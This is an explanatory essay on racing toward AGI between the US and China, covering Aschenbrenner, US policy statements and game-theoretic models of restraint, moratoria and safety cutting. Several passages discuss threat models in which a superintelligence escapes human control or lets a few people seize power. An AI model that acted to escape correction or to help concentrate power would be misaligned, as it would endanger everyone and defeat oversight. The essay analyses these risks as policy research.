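# Cooperation and deterrence as alternatives to racing toward artificial general intelligence

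## The case for racing to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at all cognitive tasks and can pursue complex goals over long periods. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading AI companies are trying to build such systems, and many officials in Washington believe the United States must build them before China does. Critics reply that a race would endanger everyone, including the winner, and that rivals would be safer if they agreed on limits or deterred each other from rushing ahead.

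In this debate, racing means making AI decisions mainly to reach AGI before competitors, accepting some loss of safety. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the racing view to argue against it. On their account, a racing state avoids laws and voluntary restraints that would slow its own developers, and tries to slow its rivals' developers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, combined both aims in August 2026 when he wrote of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the line as a sign of how widely the race narrative has spread in the United States.

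The prize in a race to AGI is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Without such a prize, countries would still compete, but they would hardly be racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody races for GDP, because there is no finishing line and a country that falls behind can catch up later.

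Proponents hold, in effect, that racing is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. The United States gains mastery by racing if China holds back, and risks subjection by holding back if China races. China can reason the same way, so both race. The result is an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, even if both would prefer that nobody raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Critics first dispute whether the payoffs really have this structure.

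### What the racing view assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that the view rests on four assumptions. The first is that AGI is technically feasible in the near future, since few people would reorganize national policy around a technology expected next century. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates have shortened a good deal since. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects it much sooner. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that "powerful AI" could be as little as one or two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. By this he meant a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10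 to 100 times human speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not contest the timing, but if it is right, it may leave little time for work on safety.

The next assumption is that a state gains a decisive strategic advantage if it controls AGI and its competitors do not. On this reasoning, AGI would automate most or all labor, large groups of AGI systems would then speed up research, production and decision-making, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. Each step could fail or take longer than the lead lasts, so whether the first state to reach AGI could dominate the rest is an open question.

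Proponents further assume that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage. They usually fear that an authoritarian state would use it to rule the world forever, abolishing free elections and making its surveillance permanent. The assumption does not depend on this scenario, since any hostile state able to dominate all others would be a grave threat. But it does not establish how much worse losing to a rival would be than a disaster that harms both sides, and the payoffs of the game depend on that comparison.

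Lastly, the case for racing requires that somebody else is racing or likely to start. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party came close to saying so in November 2026, when its investigators wrote that "both governments treat leadership in AI as a national security priority", as the news agency ANI reported in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). The argument needs a stronger claim than this, because a government can want the best AI industry in the world without hurrying toward AGI at the expense of safety. It remains to be established what China is doing and whether American conduct would change it.

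Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant all four assumptions when they argue that racing is dangerous. They then dispute two of them, that AGI would give a decisive advantage and that a rival is racing.

### Reasons to want speed

Proponents know that AGI could be dangerous, and many take seriously the possibility that AI systems could resist human control. They usually answer that developers should first solve alignment, which means learning how to get an AI system to act as its designers or users intend, and then build only aligned systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three further ways proponents argue that speed is compatible with this plan, or even helps it.

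One argument for racing is that aligned AGI could cure diseases, slow aging and raise economic growth enormously, and other things equal, it is better to have those benefits sooner. Amodei made the best-known version of this welfare case in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", where he imagined a century of scientific progress in about a decade, as Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* recounts. The argument has force because during every year of delay, people die of diseases that are curable in principle. But it would apply equally to a single developer with no rivals, who would have to weigh a year's delay against whatever safety the year could add.

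Another argument is that delay would do little for safety. Alignment researchers need capable systems to study, because results from weaker models often fail to carry over to stronger ones. They may also need capable systems to help with the research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more powerful models, although it disbanded the team behind the plan in 2024. Google DeepMind also expects future AI to help with oversight. If alignment advances only as fast as AI capabilities do, slowing capabilities slows alignment too. This weakens an objection to racing but does not supply a reason to race. It also leaves open whether a developer that has capable models would stop for six months to study them or press on because a competitor is close behind.

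The last argument starts from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds the next. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI already produced much of Anthropic's code and that this loop might be one or two years from running without people. Rendall and colleagues also think that the work of AI coding agents may be an early stage of it. An explosion would make AGI more likely to arrive soon. It would also make a small lead matter far more, because a gap of a few months between competitors could grow to generations of technology. This argument supports racing more strongly than the other two because it bears directly on the decisive advantage, but it is also the most speculative.

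### Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead

The fullest statement of the case is "Situational Awareness", a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. The series reportedly found readers in US policy circles. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), begins with military history. In 1991 Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and months to dig in. The American-led coalition, with technology perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition won with guided munitions, better sensors and sights, and early stealth aircraft, none of which were miraculous.

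Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. He thinks such a lead might defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion were fast, a lead of months might be enough.

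He then argues that China could compete. In 2024 Chinese firms could already make 7-nanometer chips. He judged these to be two to three times worse for the money than their Nvidia equivalents, but good enough. Over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. China lacked the algorithms, but he thought its spies could steal them from American laboratories almost at will. His most urgent recommendation was therefore to lock down the laboratories.

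He explains the danger of losing the race by pointing to how past dictatorships fell. They needed soldiers and police, who could desert or mount a coup. A ruler with obedient robot forces and AI that screens every citizen for disloyalty would not need them, and the regime might never end.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of, say, two years so that it can use part of it for safety, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. With a lead of only two months, he expects it to race "no holds barred" and perhaps win a ruinous victory. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because the incentives to cheat would be much stronger than under the arms control of the 1980s. That left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so cheating could gain little. He argues that an agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be more like an agreement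 to own no warheads at all, under which the first party to break out gains everything. He would instead have the United States offer China a deal once it has clearly won, promising noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against proliferation.

Aschenbrenner's argument is better than the slogans that followed it, but it has a weakness that the slogans leave out. He argues for being far ahead, and he regards a close race as about the worst situation to be in. If an American sprint prompts China to sprint too, or to steal or sabotage more, the lead shrinks and his own reasoning counts against the sprint.

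### From Washington's recommendations to presidential policy

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, endorsed the idea. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the project that built the atomic bomb. The commission asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a "DX" rating, the top priority in the US system for defense orders, on items in the AI supply chain. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. It defined AGI as systems that match humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

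The proposal had little argument or budget behind it. Anna Tong of Reuters noted at the time, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission had given no specific investment strategy. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI (the fourth assumption) and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover (the second).

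The Trump administration adopted the language of racing in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". Its epigraph quotes President Donald Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, compare the contest to the space race and state that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions to speed innovation, build infrastructure and lead abroad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count it as an endorsement of racing to AGI, but it fits their definition only loosely, because a competition to have the largest ecosystem has no point at which somebody has won. A government could also carry out much of the plan for ordinary commercial reasons.

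In 2026, President Trump stated this view in its simplest form. Asked on September 13 whether the AI industry should slow down, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he also expected winning to help with the technology's risks and attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces".

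### The companies' position

The reporter asked because Amodei had urged the industry a day earlier to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google also backed a coordinated slowdown, and that more than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favor of one. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, joined the president in defending minimal regulation.

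Amodei was among the most careful advocates of getting ahead. In 2024 he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop powerful AI before autocracies could. A critic at Current Affairs called the plan's division of the world into good and bad states "shockingly simplistic". In January 2026 Amodei warned of a runaway advantage, in which the leader uses each generation of AI to build the next and nobody catches up, and he wrote that an authoritarian country must not reach that loop first. He called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop the technology or even slow it substantially. He argued that if every company in the democracies agreed to slow down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that nobody had a way to enforce a bargain with them.

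He instead recommended denying China chips and chip-making equipment, which he regards as the greatest bottleneck. That would hold autocracies back for a few years and give democracies a buffer to build more carefully. His company repeated the priority in May, when Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

Amodei's September appeal need not be a change of mind. A leader with a buffer can slow down, and he may have judged that it was time to use that buffer. But a slowdown by agreement among Western companies is close to what he had dismissed in January, and it is safe only if the American lead is real and large. The historian Ferguson (2026) distinguishes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The executives were proposing to ease the race among companies, and Trump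 responded by invoking the race between states. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) had remarked in August that many of the main players want to believe both that AI demands collective restraint and that America must move as fast as it can.

### National interest and the good of the world

Most of these documents conflate two claims. One is that racing benefits the racer. Trump's remark and the argument that racing is a dominant strategy are both examples. This claim doesn't depend on democracy, and a strategist in Beijing could make the same case for China.

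The other claim is that the world would be better off if a particular country won. This assumes that the favored country would use its power much better than the loser would. Aschenbrenner makes this assumption when he writes about the survival of free government. Amodei makes it too, and adds that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of the regime he fears. But he also includes democracies and AI companies, including his own, among the actors who might abuse powerful AI. For him, the assumption therefore holds only if democracies accept strict limits on themselves.

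Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the claim about self-interest because it is easier to defend, and they believe their objections also defeat the moral claim. That does not always follow, because a country might knowingly accept greater danger to itself to spare others from tyranny, as countries have done in war. But the comparison with war fails when the danger is AI that nobody can control, since that would also threaten people who had no part in the decision.

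## When rival states do better by holding back

Whether racing is a dominant strategy depends on how a state ranks four outcomes: it races alone, its rival races alone, both race, or neither does. In the racing view, states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each ranks racing alone first, mutual restraint second, a mutual race third, and holding back while its rival races last.

Suppose instead that each state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, and the rest of its ranking stays the same. The game becomes a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each state wants to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race otherwise. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and both states prefer restraint.

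Anyone arguing against racing has to show that a state would rather hold back along with its rival than race alone. They also have to specify how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it risks doing the same.

### Four versions of the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that fit the racing view and change one number at each stage of their argument. The game is symmetric, so the payoffs below apply to either state.

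| Outcome for one state | Racing view | Costlier race | Smaller prize | Working cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racing view, a state gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 2 instead of 0 by racing against one that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race is much more dangerous than this, and they cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing still earns 4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0. The only change is that the states end up worse off. Much of the public argument against racing is about how terrible a race would be, but a government can accept all of it and still race if it thinks losing would be worse.

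Because they doubt that AGI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, they next cut the lone racer's payoff to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy". That is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as holding back against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because a state with any doubt about its rival's restraint can expect to do better by racing.

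Only the last version, with 5 for mutual restraint, is a trust dilemma. If the rival holds back with probability q, a state can expect 5q from holding back and 3q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better when q is more than one-third. This threshold is only an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean their numbers mainly to convey a ranking. Replacing 5 with 3.5 would keep the same ranking, but holding back would then be better only if q were more than two-thirds.

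### Does the last version assume its conclusion?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff to 5 because they expect cooperation and deterrence to reduce catastrophic risks, and think cooperation might also ease military tension. A critic can object that they assume that cooperation succeeds in order to show that it is viable.

I̶t̶ is partly a fair complaint.

The payoff describes a world in which both states hold back, so it can fairly include any good that would come of that. But two states can refrain from racing without cooperating. Each might develop AI at its own pace, share nothing and suspect the other. That is roughly the situation worth 3 in the earlier versions, where racing is weakly dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also decline to estimate how likely the necessary cooperation is. Their final numbers support the conditional claim that if an agreement worked, neither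 side would gain by leaving it.

The trust dilemma can also arise without this assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the added danger only when both states race, but a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. If those dangers lowered the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2, mutual restraint at 3 would be the best outcome. A state should then hold back if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do so. It is hard to say how much to deduct, because a lone racer has the least need to hurry and could, as Aschenbrenner hopes, use part of its lead to work on safety.

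### If a mutual race is worse than losing

In all four versions, a mutual race is better than losing to a lone racer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they set that possibility aside. If a mutual race is instead worth −1, holding back becomes strictly dominant with the working-cooperation payoffs, since it earns 5 instead of 3 against a restrained rival and 0 instead of −1 against a racing one. With the smaller prize, holding back is weakly dominant.

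With the larger prize of 4, however, the result is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each state wants to do the opposite of what it expects its rival to do. If each settles on one choice, the only stable outcomes are those in which one races and the other yields. This favors a state that can convince its rival it will not stop, but if both try this, they get the worst outcome. Greater danger therefore helps the case for restraint only if racing alone also loses its appeal.

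It is also unclear whether a state would do better by holding back when its rival is determined to race, since much of the danger would already exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposing view to its extreme by comparing an AGI race with nuclear war. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the attacker's losses from nuclear retaliation, and I its losses from carrying out the attack. A strike is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, a threshold that rises with the severity of retaliation. In the paper's AGI race, waiting does not make a global catastrophe less likely, so the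 corresponding loss drops out of the calculation and even the prospect of extinction does not deter anyone.

The reasoning is sound if the premise is true, since a state's choice should not depend on a danger it cannot affect. But the premise rules out the case in dispute, in which both states wait and nobody builds the dangerous system. The premise fits a world where a third developer would build it regardless.

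*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma by making a different assumption. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. Safety work slows capability, so a state that pauses alone falls behind, and both cut safety to the minimum. The model leaves catastrophe out of what the states try to maximize. The paper justifies this on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a prospective one. That may accurately describe how governments think, but it does not show that racing is good for them.

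### The trust dilemma in the racing view's own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states face a trust dilemma over artificial superintelligence (ASI), without relying on the benefits of cooperation. They grant the assumptions that motivate a race to ASI, namely that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these same assumptions make the race dangerous for the state that races.

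A rival that sees such a weapon coming has reason to attack before the weapon is ready. An ASI that could defeat every army would also threaten its owner if humans lost control of it, meaning that it acted against their intentions and nobody could correct or stop it. If the owner kept control, the few people in command could use the ASI to overthrow their own government. A state would face these dangers even if it raced alone, so Katzke and Futerman infer that a state confident of its rival's restraint would hold back too.

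They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. They conclude that verification, meaning methods for finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement, could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. They doubt that promises could replace verification, since no realistic commitment would outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Verification makes cheating visible without changing the payoffs, so a cheater can expect a mutual race instead of racing alone.

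But in another of their examples, the United States is about to build ASI and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. American leaders regard these outcomes as equally bad. A state that wants to minimize the chance of the worst outcome will build, because 10% is less than 20%, even though doing so carries a one-in-ten risk to human survival.

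Katzke and Futerman use the example to explain why a state might knowingly do this. The example also implies that the United States should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will. The gap between one-ninth and nine-tenths comes entirely from different guesses about how dangerous racing is. If war and domestic upheaval raised the total risk of racing from 10% to 40%, the United States would need to be only 60% sure. The trust dilemma is plausible on their assumptions, but their optimism about imperfect verification depends on racing being very dangerous.

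### Whose interests the payoffs describe

These games give each country a single set of payoffs, but leaders make the choice, and what is best for them may not be best for their citizens. Mutual restraint might be safest for the citizens of both countries even if one country's leaders would gain most by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman's warning about domestic power is an example. An ASI that let a few people escape all democratic control would benefit them but be a disaster for everyone else, and an autocrat might not see it as a danger at all. Leaders may also have personal reasons to want ASI soon, such as the hope that it would let them live much longer.

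Elections can also make a governing party's interests differ from its country's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that an American governing party also competes for power at home, with a presidential election every four years, and may make short-term choices that harm the country in the longer term.

The objection is a good one, but it does not by itself restore the prisoner's dilemma. Nuclear war and uncontrolled ASI would endanger leaders too, so leaders who fear both could still prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. They would have less reason to prefer it than their citizens, though, and would want more assurance about the rival. Much would depend on whether they personally believed they could lose control of ASI.

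### How likely the catastrophe has to be

Some opponents of a treaty think only an overwhelming risk could justify one. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that states cannot deter each other unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a state that has held back cannot retaliate once its rival's aligned superintelligence is running. A philosophy teacher answered him in a forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

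Let winning be worth W, losing −W, and catastrophe −D, and let p be the chance that the winner loses control. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. A state that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative when p is greater than W/(W + D), so mutual restraint is better and the game is a trust dilemma. Ash's 50% is therefore the right threshold only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%.

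The post also points out that this threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose. This is correct because the comparison is between racing alone and mutual restraint, and the state loses in neither. But how bad losing is does affect how much a state must trust its rival. On the post's assumptions, holding back is better only if the rival's chance of holding back is greater than (1 − p)W/(pD). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this works out to 100% when the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and 44% when the risk is 20%. When the risk is just above the threshold, a treaty is therefore possible in theory, but states that distrust each other could not reach one.

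The result also depends on how much a leader would value victory. The model sets the value of a world without superintelligence at zero, and a leader who expected winning to bring cures for every disease might set W, the value of winning, very high. If W were as large as D, Ash's figure would be right.

### A model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues provide a more detailed model of whether states would accept a moratorium, an agreed halt to developing a class of AI systems until stated conditions are met. Two states choose once, at the same time, whether to race to ASI or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing the rival win safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W = 1, the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, whoever caused it. C can exceed the value of winning, which was not possible in an earlier model of safety spending by Armstrong,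 Bostrom and Shulman.

Each state's choice sets its safety level: 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If s is a state's own safety level and r its rival's, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

The chance of winning depends on the leader's capability lead, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses trades safety for an equal gain in speed, which has the same effect as raising its capability by 0.15. If the two states are equally capable and σ = 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

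Roussel and colleagues then work out how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. Let B = (1 − s)/σ, with s at the racing level of 0.85, and let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state pauses in response to a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1.

It pauses even in response to a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

The table gives the results for a winner-take-all contest (W = 1), as multiples of the value of a safe win.

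| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, uncertainty 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Parity, uncertainty 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Leader, gap 0.2, uncertainty 0.1 | Always | C above 1.4 |
| Laggard, gap 0.2, uncertainty 0.1 | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

When the states are at parity and uncertainty is 0.1, both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. They call it Trust when the ratio of harm to value is between 1.6 and 8.9, because a mutual pause and a mutual race are then both equilibria. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, and they call the world Safe Harmony.

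The Trust range is wide, and the confidence a state needs in its rival varies greatly within it. By the same payoff formula, a state should pause at C = 2 only if it thinks its rival is at least about 79% likely to pause. The threshold falls to 48% at C = 3 and 20% at C = 5. A government that regarded catastrophe as only twice as bad as victory is good would have an interest in a moratorium, but it would need a lot of reassurance that its rival would pause too.

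Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but in their formula one of the states always wins, and greater uncertainty makes the result depend less on capability. At 0.2, a state that races while its rival pauses has a 68% chance of winning instead of 82%, so it has less to gain from cutting corners. Reducing the winner's advantage (W) to 0.7 also helps, giving thresholds of about 0.8 and 5.9 with uncertainty back at 0.1.

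A capability gap gives the two states different incentives. With a gap of 0.2 and uncertainty of 0.1, the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader has so little to gain from extra speed that it will always pause if the laggard does. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, a world that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Both race when C is below that range, and both pause when C is above it, because the laggard knows that the leader will pause.

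This is a problem for the American argument that a lead brings safety. A cautious leader that pauses may give a less cautious rival its best chance of winning, and in this model the leader accepts that risk because racing would be worse. A moratorium between unequal states would therefore have to give the laggard a reason to join, either by increasing its concern about catastrophe or by reducing what it would lose if the leader won.

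### What the model leaves out

A "moratorium" in this model only slows development. When both states pause, one of them still builds ASI, with no risk. Roussel and colleagues are therefore comparing two options, racing and slower development that is certain to be safe. Pausing would be worth less if years of extra work still left some risk of losing control. An indefinite ban would need different payoffs, because nobody would enjoy the benefits of ASI.

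The 15% risk is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction in those surveys were often around 5%. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to comparably grave outcomes. The choice matters because the same number determines both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. With a 5% risk, parity and uncertainty of 0.1, mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium only when C is above about 2.9, although a state would pause against a racing rival at a C of 5.2 instead of 8.9.

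Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. In their model, only two states matter, each chooses once and cannot react to the other, and neither can take the middle course of continuing development with more safety work. They also assume that both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. The race ends when one state wins, though in reality the loser might go on to build a dangerous ASI of its own. They expect that more competitors would leave less room for a moratorium. They judge that room to be limited now but probably growing, because polls and public statements suggest increasing concern about losing control.

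### When AGI takes time to arrive

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, and they gain something from AI in the meantime. The RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) takes both facts into account.

They start with a single choice between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of risk mitigation. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country imposes a catastrophic cost, c, on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

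(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by speeding up while the other does not. If the shared cost c is larger than this gain, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and restraint can hold if c is higher than that. A country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is greater than the gain divided by c, which is 50% when c is 3.2.

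Unlike in the model of a moratorium, a country never does better by holding back when its rival accelerates, however bad the catastrophe would be. Abraham and colleagues count the full harm as soon as one country accelerates, even if the slower one wins. The second country therefore adds no danger by accelerating too, so it may as well try to win. They recognize that the result could change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

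In the extended version, the countries choose a pace in each of many rounds, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Until it does arrive, they collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint holds when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < the interim return from mutual restraint − the interim return from accelerating alone.

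Beliefs about timelines affect the result through p, the chance that AGI arrives in each round. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds the catastrophic cost by 0.9, so that a one-time choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. If p is 10%, restraint can still hold if its interim return exceeds that of accelerating by more than 0.1. If p is 50%, the difference must be more than 0.9.

However, long timelines make restraint easier only if restraint brings higher returns than acceleration in the years before AGI, which is doubtful. A country that speeds up alone may well sell more AI products and attract more investment. In that case, a distant AGI makes restraint harder, because the profits come every year while the catastrophe that should deter acceleration is far off. Abraham and colleagues state the condition but do not estimate whether restraint or acceleration brings the higher return.

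Restraint has a better chance if countries can respond to each other's choices. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" agreement, under which both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A country that breaks the agreement gains for one round but loses the benefits of mutual restraint in all later rounds. If AGI is unlikely enough in each round, the agreement can hold as long as countries do better before AGI arrives under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. This condition is much easier to meet than requiring mutual restraint to be better than accelerating alone.

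Suppose the gain from accelerating is 5 and the harm from catastrophe 2, which in a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Let each country's interim return be 1 if both hold back, 2 if it alone accelerates and 0 if both accelerate. The agreement holds if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, because a breach would sacrifice many rounds of benefits, but it fails if the chance is 50%. If leaders expect AGI within a year or two, as Amodei thought possible in January 2026, the threat of later punishment loses most of its deterrent effect. The threat also requires each country to find out quickly when the other has accelerated.

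Repeated play does not always favor restraint, either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models a contest in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, even though cooperation would bring the fastest growth. Repetition, AGI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

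Abraham and colleagues also think that cooperation depends on a shared belief that the catastrophic risk outweighs the advantage of being first. Even then, they expect countries to keep accelerating until they have ways to share information and check each other's commitments. Their case for restraint also depends on the assumption that acceleration increases the danger. If a country could move faster without reducing safety, c would be zero, and accelerating would be the better choice whatever its rival did.

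## How competition shifts effort from safety to speed

Abraham and colleagues assume that a country makes catastrophe more likely when it speeds up. This assumption needs a defense, because a developer would suffer along with everyone else if its AI caused a catastrophe, and so has reason to be careful. Economists and political scientists have built several models of why a developer might cut safety anyway. In all of them, a developer that drops a precaution gains an edge over its rivals, while the added danger falls on everyone. If a rival is already taking the same risk, a cautious developer may lose the race without making anybody much safer.

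### How a close rival limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the standard model of this idea. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

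A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the laggard must set its own safety just under s − Δ, which is then roughly its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, so overtaking is not worth the risk as long as s is no more than Δ/e. In equilibrium, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest that gives the laggard no reason to overtake, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

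With enmity at its maximum and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls by half, the leader can double its safety level, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. In both cases, the leader cuts precautions because a competitor is close behind, not because it wants to be reckless. This formalizes Aschenbrenner's point that a developer needs a long lead to be able to take precautions.

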